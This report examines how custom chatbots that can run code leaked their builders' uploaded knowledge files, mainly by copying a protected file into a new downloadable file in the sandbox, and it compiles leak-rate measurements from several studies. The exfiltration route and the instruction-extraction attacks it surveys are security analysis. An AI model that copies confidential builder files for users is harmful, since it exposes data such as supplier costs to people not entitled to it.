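# Download links as a way for uploaded knowledge files to leak from chatbots that can run code

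## How a chatbot stores and uses the files its builder uploads

A custom chatbot, or assistant, is a general-purpose language model that one person has set up for a particular job and opened to others. The best-known kind is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, reference files and choice of tools, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023. The person who configures an assistant is its builder, and anyone who chats with it is a user. Knowledge files are the documents the builder uploads for the assistant to use.

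Some assistants can also run code and give the user finished files through a link in the chat. Together, these abilities can let a user download the builder's own files. Most measurements of this leak concern custom GPTs, which OpenAI is replacing with plugins. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* describes plugins as bundles of reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps.

A shop that sells coffee machines to cafés might set up an assistant to answer customers' questions and prepare quotes. The shop's owner, who is the builder, uploads a product catalogue and a price list. The price list is a spreadsheet with a row for each machine and columns for the advertised price, the supplier's cost and the lowest price the shop will accept. The assistant needs every column to calculate a discount. The customer, who is the user, is entitled to the advertised price and the quote, but nothing else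 on the sheet. A customer who obtained the whole sheet could open every negotiation at the shop's lowest price, and a competitor could learn what the shop pays its suppliers.

### Upload and storage

The owner gives the assistant instructions, which tell the model how to behave and what to avoid, and knowledge files, which supply facts for its answers. *Creating and editing GPTs*, OpenAI's help page for builders, recommends knowledge files for documentation, guides, handbooks and "internal content", so a shop that uploads a working price list is using the feature much as OpenAI intends.

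A builder can attach up to 20 files of up to 512 MB each, or about 10 GB in all. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a study of the whole route these files take, also gives a limit of two million tokens per file. A token is a word or part of one. OpenAI estimates that 128,000 tokens fill roughly 200 pages, so one file could hold about 3,000 pages. The shop's price list is far below all of these limits.

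The owner's browser sends the file to OpenAI's servers, which store it in a database and retrieve it when a conversation needs it. The file stays there until the owner removes it or deletes the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules the data for erasure within 30 days, unless it must keep the data longer for security or legal reasons.

At this stage, permissions determine who can read the price list. A permission is a rule that software outside the model enforces, whatever the model writes. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists three levels. People with "Can chat" may only use the assistant, people with "Can view settings" may also look at its configuration, and people with "Can edit" may change it. Knowledge files are part of the configuration, so colleagues at either of the two higher levels can presumably see at least that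 the price list exists. Customers get neither level, because assistants shared by public link or published in the GPT Store, OpenAI's public catalogue, do not support "Can view settings". The stored list is therefore open to the owner, the colleagues she gives access and OpenAI, which keeps the database.

The owner might also add an instruction forbidding the assistant to reveal the supplier's cost. The model may not follow it, so it does not work as an access permission. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* has a section of advice for builders whose assistants do not follow their instructions.

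### Retrieval

A customer now asks what ten machines would cost. The model can use the price list only if software puts the relevant text in its context window, the text it works from when it writes an answer. A tool called retrieval finds passages in the knowledge files and puts them there.

How a chatbot stores and uses a file depends on the file's type. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, written for the version of ChatGPT that large organisations buy. If the owner saved her price list as a PDF, the software extracts the text, pastes as much of it as it can directly into the context window and also sends it to a private search index. If the documents total less than 110,000 tokens, their full text goes into the window. If they total more, the software first divides 55,000 tokens evenly among the documents, then divides another 55,000 in proportion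 to what remains of each.

Suppose the catalogue has 200,000 tokens and the price list has 30,000. Each receives 27,500 places in the first step, which leaves 172,500 tokens of the catalogue and 2,500 of the price list. In the second step, the catalogue takes about 54,200 of the remaining places and the price list about 800. The window ends up with about 41% of the catalogue and 94% of the price list. Small files go in almost whole, and these often include confidential files.

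OpenAI warns that these details may change. In 2024, Shen and colleagues inferred a similar limit of about 100,000 tokens from the traffic of custom GPTs. In their tests, however, the smallest files were included first, whereas OpenAI describes an even split. Under either rule, a short price list is more likely than a long file to be included in full.

The software can still search text that does not fit. Its index stores passages along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A question about a bulk discount can therefore find a paragraph headed "trade terms". The software combines this with an ordinary keyword search. OpenAI's version of the tool for developers also rewrites the user's question to suit the search, splits complicated questions into several searches and ranks the results again before the model answers.

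The model can read the price list, and the customer can read whatever the model repeats from it. OpenAI's three permission levels apply to the whole assistant, so the owner cannot use them to give customers access to the catalogue but not the price list. The customer's browser may also receive more than the chat displays. Shen and colleagues found that the server sent it the text of retrieved files in background messages.

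OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload?* explains that content a conversation has drawn from a file stays accessible for the life of that conversation, even if the file is later removed, but only to the person who holds the conversation. If the owner withdraws a price list on Monday, a customer who opened a chat the previous Friday may still have passages of it there.

### The code sandbox and the download link

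The owner kept her list as a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT Enterprise handles spreadsheets by running code on them, even when they contain mostly text. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer where the assistant can run programs and create files. OpenAI calls this feature Code Interpreter, or Code Interpreter & Data Analysis in the settings of a custom GPT. The builder decides whether to switch it on, but a custom GPT accepts some file types only when it is on.

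Arithmetic is the plainest reason for having a sandbox. A language model can make mistakes when it composes a total word by word, whereas a short program adds up a column of 400 prices the same way every time. When the program fails, the model can rewrite it and run it again. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* also lists tables, charts and statistical analysis as uses. OpenAI's *Improvements to data analysis in ChatGPT* (2024) announced charts that users could customise and download for presentations and documents. For the shop, the useful product is a file containing a finished quote for ten machines, with the discount and total worked out, which the café's owner can forward to an accountant.

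OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, which covers the developers' version, describes a "fully sandboxed virtual machine", a computer simulated in software and isolated from others, on which the model runs Python code. The machine has 1 GB of memory unless the developer asks for more, and it holds both the files that people upload and the files that the model generates. It expires after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI discards its contents. In ChatGPT, the Python environment cannot make external web requests.

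Shen and colleagues report that when Code Interpreter is on, the platform places all of a custom GPT's knowledge files in the sandbox. The format of the price list matters less here than it did for retrieval, because the PDF version would be in the sandbox too, and OpenAI notes that Code Interpreter can work on any type of file. Any program the model writes in that session can read every column of the list.

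The customer cannot browse the sandbox directly, but their requests shape the programs that the model writes. A program that can read the price list to calculate a fair discount can also read the supplier's cost. The sandbox isolates code from the internet and from OpenAI's other machines, but not from the price list, which has to be inside for the calculation to work.

A quote left in the sandbox would be deleted along with it, so the assistant posts a download link in the chat. When the customer clicks the link, the browser saves the file from the sandbox to the customer's computer. The assistant can offer these links because it has a sandbox. When a custom GPT fails to return downloadable files, OpenAI tells the builder to check first whether Code Interpreter is on.

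The quote is a derived file, which is a new file that code in the sandbox makes from a knowledge file, whether by transforming it or copying it exactly. Customers are supposed to be able to download the quote but not the price list. Shen and colleagues found that the platform lets only the builder download an original knowledge file, and a user who clicks a link to one gets an error message. Once a customer has downloaded any file, the owner no longer controls that copy. Deleting the assistant starts the 30-day clock for OpenAI's copy but doesn't affect the customer's.

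### How many assistants hold files

On 17 July 2024, Shen and colleagues ran a program that searched the GPT Store for each of the 10,000 most common English words and saved the description of every custom GPT that came up. It collected 651,022 GPTs, of which 154,870 (24%) had knowledge files, with an average of four files each. The GPTs exposed to leaks through download links are those that had both knowledge files and Code Interpreter turned on. There were 83,208 of these, which is 54% of the GPTs with files and about one in eight of all the GPTs collected.

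The builders had uploaded 175 types of file. PDFs were the most common (406,411), far ahead of Word documents (56,245) and plain text files (55,040). Retrieval can handle all three without running code, so many builders may have had the sandbox on without needing it to read their files. They may have wanted it for calculations or for making documents, but the listings do not record their reasons.

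The crawl gives only a lower bound on the total number of custom GPTs. OpenAI reported in January 2024 that people had created three million, and a search of the public store misses every assistant that a builder kept private or shared only inside a company. It probably also misses some whose names and descriptions are not in English. Price lists and other internal documents seem more likely to be in company assistants than in public ones, so the crawl is a poor guide to how many confidential files are at risk. It does show how often public assistants have both knowledge files and a sandbox, the two conditions for this kind of leak.

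### Two kinds of theft

In security, exfiltration means moving data to someone not entitled to it. It can happen through an assistant in two ways, which differ in who loses the data. *Opening A Pandora's Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks involving custom GPTs by which party is malicious: a malicious GPT against an honest user, a malicious user against an honest GPT, or a malicious GPT and user who spread harmful material between them.

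When an outsider takes the user's data, the café owner is the victim. She might upload her accounts to ask which machine she can afford, and a dishonest builder might have set up the assistant to pass them on. Tao and colleagues give the example of a GPT that offers to correct a tax form but changes the social security number and secretly sends the private details elsewhere. OpenAI states that builders cannot view users' conversations with their GPTs, so a dishonest builder needs another channel, such as an action, which is a builder-defined connection to an outside service.

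When a user takes the builder's file, the victim is the shop. Download links make this theft easy, and the rest of this report is about it. Shen and colleagues assumed an attacker with a registered account and no access to OpenAI's internal systems, which describes any customer of the shop. The sandbox's ban on web requests hinders someone trying to smuggle out the café's accounts, but it doesn't hinder this attacker, who needs no outside service because the download link delivers the file straight to the person who asked for it.

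## Why a protected file loses its protection when it is copied

When a customer of the coffee-machine shop clicks a download link, software on OpenAI's servers, not the model, decides whether to send the file. The restriction is therefore a real permission rather than an instruction to the model. Shen and colleagues inferred how it worked by comparing which downloads succeeded for which people. Users who try to download an original knowledge file get a 403 error with the text "File not found". Web servers use 403 when they refuse a request and normally use 404 when they can't find a file, so the file was almost certainly there and the server refused to send it to anyone but the builder.

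### Which rule applies to which file

The refusal covered only the stored file. Code in the sandbox can read the price list, so it can also write the same contents into a new file. Shen and colleagues found that a user who got the error on an original could download a new file with identical contents. The platform evidently let only the builder download files the builder had uploaded, but let the user download files that code had made during a session, meaning one user's period of work in the sandbox. A copy of the price list was a file made by code, so the user could download it.

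| File | Whose file it counts as | Who may download it | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list, as uploaded | The shop's owner | The shop's owner | Advertised price, supplier's cost and lowest acceptable price of every machine |
| Quote for ten machines | The customer's session | The customer | The ten machines, the discount and the total |
| Copy of the price list, made in the sandbox | The customer's session | The customer | Everything in the uploaded price list |

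The platform treated the quote and the copy of the protected file alike because it considered only where a file came from, not what it contained. That rule is right for the quote, which the customer asked for and couldn't use without downloading, but wrong for the copy.

Ordinary operating systems treat copies in much the same way. On a shared office computer, an employee who is allowed to read a file can usually save a copy that belongs to her. She learns nothing new by copying it, because she could already read the original. But in the shop's assistant, the program that reads the price list has different rights from the person who receives the copy.

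A platform can't simply block every file that resembles a knowledge file, because some builders want users to have a near-copy. In *Suddenly, my GPT stopped recognizing the file path for knowledge-base files. REPOST*, a January 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a builder describes an assistant that opens a Word template from its knowledge files, fills in the blanks from documents that the user attaches, and returns the result. This assistant is meant to give the user almost all of the builder's file. A template and a price list can both be ordinary office documents, so the platform can't tell from the file type which one the builder meant to give away.

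Shen and colleagues could not see OpenAI's code, so they could observe only the effects of the rule. The server may have kept a list of the uploaded files, or it may have checked a file's name or location. Any of these methods would explain the results, because each would leave a new file unprotected.

### Broken access control

Access control determines who may do what in a system. According to *A01:2021* (2021) by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, it is meant to ensure that users cannot "act outside of their intended permissions". A failure to do this is called broken access control, and one typical result is that information reaches people who have no right to it. Shen and colleagues classify the copying fault as broken access control.

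The category fits only if OpenAI intended to keep the files from users. The error on original files is good evidence that it did, because a company willing to let customers download the price list would have no reason to block everyone except the shop's owner from downloading the original. A downloadable copy let users get around that restriction.

Shen and colleagues also call the fault privilege escalation, which means that a user gains rights beyond those the system gave them. This term fits less well because the customer's account never gains the owner's rights. The customer still can't change the assistant or download the original price list, but its contents are now in a file that the customer is allowed to download. Stricter identity checks at the download link would therefore not prevent the leak, since the customer is entitled to files from their own session.

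The current edition of OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks broken access control as the most serious risk, as the 2021 edition did. Contributors supplied data on more than 2.8 million applications. On average, 3.73% of those they tested had at least one of the 40 weaknesses that OWASP groups under broken access control. Cryptographic failures were slightly more common, at 3.80%, but rank fourth. The ranking is also based on how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage it does.

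These figures cover software in general and include no estimate for chatbots. OWASP also warns that testers can take years to develop reliable tests for a new kind of weakness, so its data lags. The copying fault would be easy to miss, because a tester who logged in as a customer and tried to download the price list would have got the error and recorded that the control worked.

### The confused deputy

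The assistant works for both the shop's owner and the customer, and each gives it different rights. A program in this position can misuse one party's rights for the other's benefit. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem in a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

In about 1977, Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into code a machine can run. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so its engineers let the compiler write files in its own directory, where the statistics file was. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

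A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the notes there. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, so it allowed the request, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. It should have used Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and only the customer's to write the notes. The operating system would then have refused to write the notes.

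He was not satisfied with the obvious repairs. The compiler could have rejected the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would later hold more. The rules for when a program could open a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors". Tymshare then let programs choose between two authorities, but some applications needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a token for the file where the notes should go, and a customer without a token for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

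Like the compiler, the shop's assistant has two sources of authority. The owner gives it the right to read the price list, and the customer gives it the job of producing a file. Code in the sandbox reads the list under the owner's authority and saves the result where the customer can download it. The platform separates the owner's authority from the customer's for the original file, but not for a new file with the same contents.

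The comparison is imperfect because the shop's customer has more control. Tymshare's compiler was a fixed program, and the customer supplied only a file name. The model in the shop's assistant writes a new program for each request, and the customer's words influence what that program does. The shop's owner can't inspect these programs in advance the way Tymshare's engineers could inspect their compiler.

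Unlike Hardy's compiler, which could not distinguish billing records from any other file, a language model can decline a request. It can often detect that a request for the whole price list is out of place in a conversation about ten coffee machines.

People may therefore disagree about which part of the system is the deputy. If it is the model, the natural fix is to improve its judgement. If it is the platform, which runs whatever code the model writes and offers the result for download, the fix is to change what the platform allows. The second reading is more useful for finding a fix, because OpenAI had already taken the decision about original files away from the model, and its rule was too narrow to cover copies, regardless of the model's judgement.

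Hardy's remedy, capabilities, carries over only in part. Capabilities could stop customers from making the compiler write its notes over the billing records without making it less useful, because it had no need to do that. The assistant, however, needs to read the price list to work out a discount, and code with proper tokens for reading the list and writing the quote could still copy the whole list into the quote. Capabilities would limit which files the code could open, so a customer who asked about opening hours need never have the price list in their sandbox. During a quote, the platform would also need a rule about where information may go, such as a label that passes from the price list to any file made from it.

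Tymshare lost its billing records, but the shop's owner would still have her price list, unchanged. She can't read her customers' conversations, so she might not learn of the leak until their offers suggested that they knew what was in the list.

### How OpenAI's check changed

On 10 November 2023, four days after OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* reported that users could get a builder's files by asking for them. The reporter confirmed this on his own custom GPT, but that test is weak evidence because builders could download their own files even after OpenAI restricted access.

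Levels.fyi, a company that analyses salaries, uploaded a spreadsheet of pay at technology companies so that its custom GPT could draw charts in answer to users' questions. Users could download the spreadsheet itself. Like the shop, Levels.fyi needed the assistant to read the whole file, but it intended users to get only a chart showing a small part of it.

By 14 November, OpenAI had added a warning to builders who uploaded files that conversations might include file contents and that files could be downloaded when Code Interpreter was on. OpenAI had not commented on the reports, and The Decoder could not tell whether the company regarded the downloads as a bug or a feature. The warning suggests that, at least for the moment, OpenAI expected builders to plan around the downloads. Under that policy, users who downloaded files were not breaking an intended restriction, so "broken access control"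 fits this period less well than the later one.

Tao and colleagues, who wrote before the GPT Store opened in early 2024, also describe knowledge files as downloadable when Code Interpreter is on. Their wording is close to OpenAI's warning, so they may have been repeating it rather than reporting their own test.

OpenAI seems not to have announced when it began refusing to give users the original files. The best clue comes from *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024), by Zhang and colleagues. According to Shen and colleagues, Zhang's team tried to download original knowledge files, had little success, and blamed unknown problems with ChatGPT's servers. Shen and colleagues believe the new restriction was the cause. If so, OpenAI had introduced it by early 2024, a few months after the warning.

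That explanation is plausible, but there may be others. In six of the GPTs that Shen and colleagues tested later, a system error stopped all downloads, even of files that users had supplied themselves. Similar errors could explain some of the earlier failures.

OpenAI fixed a related fault in this period, but that fix did not address the copying fault. *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, described how all the GPTs a user opened shared a single sandbox. When a GPT ran code, the platform copied its knowledge files into that sandbox, where any other GPT the user opened could read them. A dishonest builder could use this to steal files from a user's other conversations.

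The blog's author reported the problem in early November 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it was a security problem and addressed it in May 2024. Separating the sandboxes protects one assistant's files from another assistant, but it does not stop a customer from getting a copy of the price list from the shop's own assistant.

Shen and colleagues tested copies after that repair, probably around 13 December 2024, the date of one of the message logs they reproduce. They obtained files from 284 of the 296 GPTs that had Code Interpreter on. Of the twelve failures, six were the GPTs with the general download error, and in the other six the builder had instructed the assistant not to disclose its files. The platform's own restriction, which worked on original files, did not stop a copy in any of these twelve GPTs.

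Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which acknowledged them. This shows that OpenAI received the report, but not that it agreed with the diagnosis or changed anything, and the researchers do not describe a fix.

### Whether the fault remains

As of late 2026, it is unclear whether users can still download a copy of a protected file. OpenAI's help page on creating GPTs explains how to attach knowledge files but not whether users can download them, and its troubleshooting page covers failed downloads. Neither page mentions a change in how copies are treated, and OpenAI appears not to have announced one elsewhere. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the fault remains, because OpenAI also seems to have restricted the original files without announcing it.

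One sign of a change is a builder's report in the 2026 forum thread *Custom GPT code interpreter doesn't work on non-creator accounts*. The builder describes testing an assistant that calculates the average and spread of numbers in a user's spreadsheet. The code ran on both the builder's account and a second account. After the builder attached a knowledge file, trying both a PDF and a plain text file, the code still ran for the builder but failed on the second account. OpenAI had not resolved the problem when the builder posted a follow-up.

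If this is how custom GPTs now work for everyone, it would close the copying route, because code that can't run for a customer can't copy the price list for them. The failure could be a deliberate restriction, since it occurs in exactly the situation where a leak could happen, when someone other than the builder uses an assistant that has both knowledge files and a sandbox.

There are good reasons to doubt that the restriction is deliberate. The builder regards the failure as a bug, and the test involved one person and two accounts. A deliberate restriction would prevent the shop's assistant from preparing quotes for any customer, which is a large loss for builders to discover by accident. OpenAI does not warn in its help pages that Code Interpreter may work only for the builder.

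The failure could also be a side effect of a narrower change. If the platform began loading knowledge files into the sandbox with the user's rights instead of the assistant's, it would have to refuse files the user isn't allowed to read, and that might stop the code from running. This would be close to the separation of authorities that Hardy wanted, but nothing in the thread confirms that the platform made this change.

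The thread about the Word template provides a little more evidence. The template disappeared from the sandbox one day in January 2026 and was back by the next day, which means the platform was still placing knowledge files in at least some sandboxes at that time. The builder seems to have been testing from their own account, so other users' sandboxes may have contained different files.

The 2026 thread *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files* describes access to an original file without running code. A builder found that the ChatGPT iPhone app opened a complete knowledge file when the builder tapped its name in a citation. On a Mac, the name appeared but the file did not open. The builder tested only the account that created the assistant. If the app opens the file only for builders, the permission is working as intended. If it also opens the file for customers, they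 don't need a copy to read it.

Another test like that of Shen and colleagues, run from accounts other than the builder's, would settle whether users can still download copies of protected files. There is little time to run one on custom GPTs, because OpenAI plans to retire most of them on 11 December 2026. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and organisations with an approved extension have until 11 February 2027. Until those dates, people can keep using existing custom GPTs that their builders have not moved to plugins, and any fault that OpenAI has not repaired will remain.

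## Names, passages and original files: three degrees of leak and how often each was measured

Published estimates of how often custom GPTs leak their knowledge files range from 12.7% to 100%. Researchers tested different GPTs at different times and counted different events as leaks. A customer of the coffee-machine shop might learn only that the assistant holds a spreadsheet called "supplier costs" (a name leak), see some of its rows (a passage leak) or download the whole spreadsheet (a file leak). The rate of one kind of leak is weak evidence about the rates of the others.

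The three kinds of leak do different amounts of damage. A competitor can learn from the file's name that the assistant has the shop's costs, which may be reason enough to keep asking. A leaked passage can contain anything from one price to nearly the whole list. A leaked file gives away everything at once, including columns the customer did not know to ask about.

The three degrees of leak also need different evidence. A language model may hallucinate, listing files that do not exist or making up a believable price for a grinder. If a builder uploads a famous textbook, the model may recite lines it learned in training without opening the file.

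A downloaded original is much harder to fake, because a model is unlikely to produce a 300-page book, with its cover and page layout, during a chat. Short, plain files are an exception, since code in the sandbox could write a spreadsheet with invented rows. A careful tester would compare such a file with an independent record, like the file size the platform gives for the original.

### Five routes out of the platform

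Shen and colleagues, who presented their study at a computational linguistics conference in Vienna in July 2025, looked for file data in three places: the GPT Store descriptions they crawled in July 2024, the replies shown in the chat window, and the messages that OpenAI's servers sent to the browser during conversations, including those the chat window did not display.

The researchers estimated that talking to every GPT in the store would take four to six years, because they had only four paid accounts, each limited to 40 prompts every three hours. They instead chose the 1,000 most-used GPTs and 500 others at random, and reached 1,466 of them, so their conversation data is weighted towards popular GPTs.

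File data left the platform by five routes:

| Route | What the user could get | Kind of leak | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store description | Each file's ID and type, and the number of files | Less than a name | All 154,870 GPTs with files |
| Start-up message | ID, name, type and size | Name | Every conversation with a GPT that had files |
| Retrieval messages | ID, name and text | Passage, often the full text | 55.3% of files in the tested GPTs |
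| The assistant's reply | Names and text, possibly invented | Name or passage | Varied with Code Interpreter |
| Download link | The file itself | File | 284 of 296 GPTs with Code Interpreter on |

The store descriptions, start-up messages and retrieval messages leaked data without the model's involvement. The server sent more than the page needed and relied on the browser not to show it. A user who knew how to read the browser's network traffic could see the extra data, so no instruction to the model could have protected the file names.

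Much of what this revealed was dull. Many of the files were pictures made with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, and still had their automatic names. The average file was 117,686 tokens long, or about 180 pages by OpenAI's estimate.

Retrieval messages exposed 320 of 360 Word documents (89%) and 668 of 845 plain text files (79%), but only 1,752 of 3,404 PDFs (51%). Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the limit on retrieved text, which admitted the smallest files first.

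For a short Word document, a passage leak could be almost as bad as a file leak, since the browser received all the text, just without the formatting. Spreadsheets are not among the 14 file types that the researchers list as leaking this way, so the shop's price list, kept as a spreadsheet, may have been safe from retrieval messages but still exposed through the download link.

### The download test

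Shen and colleagues tried to download the knowledge files of 450 GPTs from an ordinary user's account. By copying files, they got some out of 284 of the 296 GPTs that had Code Interpreter on. In total, they obtained 1,177 of the 1,266 files that these 296 GPTs held. They obtained none of the 587 files held by the 154 GPTs with Code Interpreter off.

The researchers got no files from twelve GPTs, but six of these had the general error that broke every download. The error was not a deliberate protection, and an assistant with it could not deliver a quote either. Without these six, the researchers got files from 284 of 290 GPTs, or 97.9%.

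In the other six GPTs, which had instructions against disclosure, the model refused to provide links. But the contents still reached the browser in retrieval messages, which is how the researchers read the builders' instructions. These GPTs leaked passages but not original files, a distinction that a survey recording only "leaked" or "did not leak" would have missed.

The test did not account for 89 files. The twelve GPTs could have held all of them, since a builder can attach up to 20 files to each. It is also possible that some of the 284 GPTs released only part of what they held. The published totals fit both explanations.

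### How far the numbers can be trusted

The rate of 95.95% comes from a sample of 296 GPTs, and another sample of that size would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves the result. It is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of GPTs sampled and *p* is the share that leaked. Here it is about 1.1 percentage points. Roughly two standard errors either way gives a range of 94% to 98%. Wilson's method, which works better for shares close to 100%, gives 93% to 98%.

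Shen and colleagues quote a margin of error of 4.6 points, which is the worst case for all 450 GPTs, when exactly half of them leak. The worst case for the 296 would be 5.7 points, but the margin for a rate near 96% is much smaller than either figure.

The test found no original files leaking from the 154 GPTs without Code Interpreter, which alone rules out a leak rate much above 2%. If a share *p* of such GPTs leaked original files, the chance of finding none in 154 would be (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.9%. A stronger reason to believe the true rate is close to zero is that a GPT without a sandbox cannot offer download links.

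To estimate how many GPTs in the store were at risk, Shen and colleagues then multiplied the 83,208 GPTs with both knowledge files and Code Interpreter by 95.95%, which gives 79,838. Allowing for sampling error, the range is about 77,400 to 81,300.

The 450 GPTs do not look like a random draw from the whole store, which may be a bigger problem than sampling error. Across the store, 54% of GPTs with files had Code Interpreter on, compared with 66% of the sample. That gap is about five standard errors, far too large to be chance. Shen and colleagues describe the GPTs as randomly picked, but they may have picked them from the 1,466 they had already contacted, most of which were among the store's most popular.

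The sample's tilt toward popular GPTs probably does not change the estimate much. The weakness was in the platform and worked the same way in every GPT, so the leak rate depended mainly on how many GPTs had broken downloads or refused effectively. If builders of popular GPTs took more care to forbid disclosure, the rate across the store would be a little higher than in the sample. The estimate would be badly wrong only if broken downloads or effective refusals were much more common among obscure GPTs, and the study gives no evidence of that.

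The estimate of 388,656 files at risk is less reliable. The researchers obtained an average of about four files per GPT tested with Code Interpreter on, counting the twelve failures. Multiplying that average by 83,208 gives about 331,000. They do not show their calculation, but they may have started from the number of files in the store's descriptions instead, which would explain the difference.

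Both totals estimate how many GPTs would have released files to someone who tried in 2024. Nobody has published a count of how many users tried.

### Invented file names

The researchers asked the GPTs to list their files, extracted the names from the replies, and compared them with the names in the platform's background messages. Those messages were a reliable reference because the names in the start-up messages matched those in the retrieval messages.

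The replies had an accuracy of 0.842 over 4,515 files with Code Interpreter on, and 0.654 over 2,005 files with it off. Roughly one in eight of the file names in the replies was wrong with the tool on (a precision of 0.879), and one in three with it off (0.676). Some GPTs listed only a few of their files, while others made up file names.

Code Interpreter probably helps because a program can read the actual list of files in the sandbox, whereas a model without it has to put the list together from whatever is in its context window. In the shop's case, a model without a file list might well answer "price list" and "product catalogue", since shops usually have those documents. A tester who didn't know what the owner had uploaded would record that answer as a successful leak.

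### What earlier surveys counted

Earlier researchers had no such record, and most judged success by the chatbot's reply. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 made by others, within weeks of when custom GPTs launched. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) began with the 10,000 most-used GPTs and found 7,706 still open to the public in February 2024. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) ran automated tests on 1,000 GPTs, favouring those that could run code and handle files.

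| Survey | GPTs tested for file leaks | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 24 | Obtaining the wanted information within three attempts | 24 of 24 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,638 | File names and links in the reply | 2,322 (88%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,638 | File contents | 335 (12.7%) |
| Su and colleagues | 1,000 | A reply judged to reveal knowledge files | 412 (41.2%) |
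| Shen and colleagues | 296 with Code Interpreter on | Downloading files | 284 (95.95%) |
| Shen and colleagues | 154 with Code Interpreter off | Downloading files | 0 |

The 100% file extraction rate in the survey by Yu and colleagues comes from only 24 GPTs. The figure of more than 200 in their title is the number of GPTs from which they tried to extract the builders' instructions. If the true rate for files were 88%, 24 successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

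Their 24 successes also mix passage leaks with file leaks. Ten of the GPTs had no Code Interpreter, and in the example printed from this group, the assistant offers the first 50 lines of a file in the chat. In the example from the 14 GPTs with the tool, it offers a download link. Counting these together hides the difference that Shen and colleagues later measured between GPTs with Code Interpreter, where the rate was near 96%, and those without it, where it was zero.

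Zhang and colleagues come closest to showing why the kinds of leak need separate counts, because they recorded two in the same GPTs. They got names and links easily but not contents, probably because OpenAI had begun to block downloads of original files. The leak rate was 88% if a link appearing in the chat counted as a leak, but 12.7% if the link also had to work when clicked.

Some of those links may never have worked. In the store as a whole, only about half the GPTs with files had the sandbox that a real download needs. If the share among Zhang's popular GPTs was similar, much of the 88% must have been file names alone, or links that the model made up.

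A complete block on original files should have prevented all 335 successes. OpenAI may have introduced the block during the survey, or some GPTs may have shown the contents in the chat. Zhang and colleagues do not distinguish between these possibilities.

They also found that popular GPTs were becoming harder to extract instructions from. In weekly tests of the 500 most-used GPTs from March 2024, the success rate was more than ten percentage points lower than for the larger group in February. They suspected that builders were adding protections. The lower rate supports the idea that a sample of popular GPTs, like the one Shen and colleagues probably used, would slightly understate the leak rate elsewhere in the store.

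Su and colleagues selected GPTs for features linked to security risks, but they do not report how many of the 1,000 had knowledge files. An assistant with no files cannot leak any, so the rate among those that had files could be far above 41.2%. Their example of a leak is a reply listing file names, some of which may be invented.

Su and colleagues say the GPTs that resisted had a Code Interpreter setting that stopped users from running code. Their description of the setting is unclear, but if they mean that the tool was off, this fits the results of the later download test.

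### Other platforms and later tests

The download test covered one platform in 2024. Shen and colleagues also briefly checked two others by building bots around four test documents of their own. On Poe, a Quora service that offers bots from many makers, users could click a button to open a window showing the names and text of the files behind an answer, which is a passage leak by design. On FlowGPT, a community library of bots, the researchers found no file data in the background messages, and the bot declined every request.

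These checks are too small to give a rate for either service. They show that passage leaks depend on each platform's choices, but not that the 95.95% figure applies to other products that combine uploaded files with code.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the download test on custom GPTs. The closest is *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025). Its tests probably date from the second half of 2025, because it lists GPT-5 among the models that run GPTs. Wu, Wu and Zheng examined the top GPTs in each category of the store. Only five had knowledge files, 24 in all, and 17 of those belonged to one GPT.

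Wu and colleagues report success with all 24, but they counted a success whenever the GPT produced the requested details. They had no independent record of the files to check these against, and they did not test downloads. Five GPTs are also too few to estimate a rate reliably. Even if only 55% of such GPTs leaked, all five in a sample would leak about one time in twenty.

They found that knowledge files and users' uploads were in the same folder of the sandbox. This suggests that ordinary users' sandboxes still held knowledge files a year after the download test. It is better evidence than builders' reports from their own accounts, because they were testing other people's GPTs. It does not show that users could still download copies.

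A much larger survey, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), covered 14,904 GPTs and classed 95% as lacking adequate defences. Its main results concern attacks such as role-play, instruction extraction and phishing, so the 95% is not a rate of file leaks, although it is close to the 95.95% from the download test.

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a better way to measure passage leaks. It treats a knowledge source as a collection of items, such as passages or database records, which an attacker tries to rebuild from the answers to a limited number of questions. It then scores the result on coverage, which is how much of the source the attacker recovered, and fidelity, which is how closely the recovered content matches the original. A customer who recovered 300 rows of a 400-row price list, but with many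 wrong prices, would have high coverage and low fidelity. Downloading the original file would give full scores on both after a single request.

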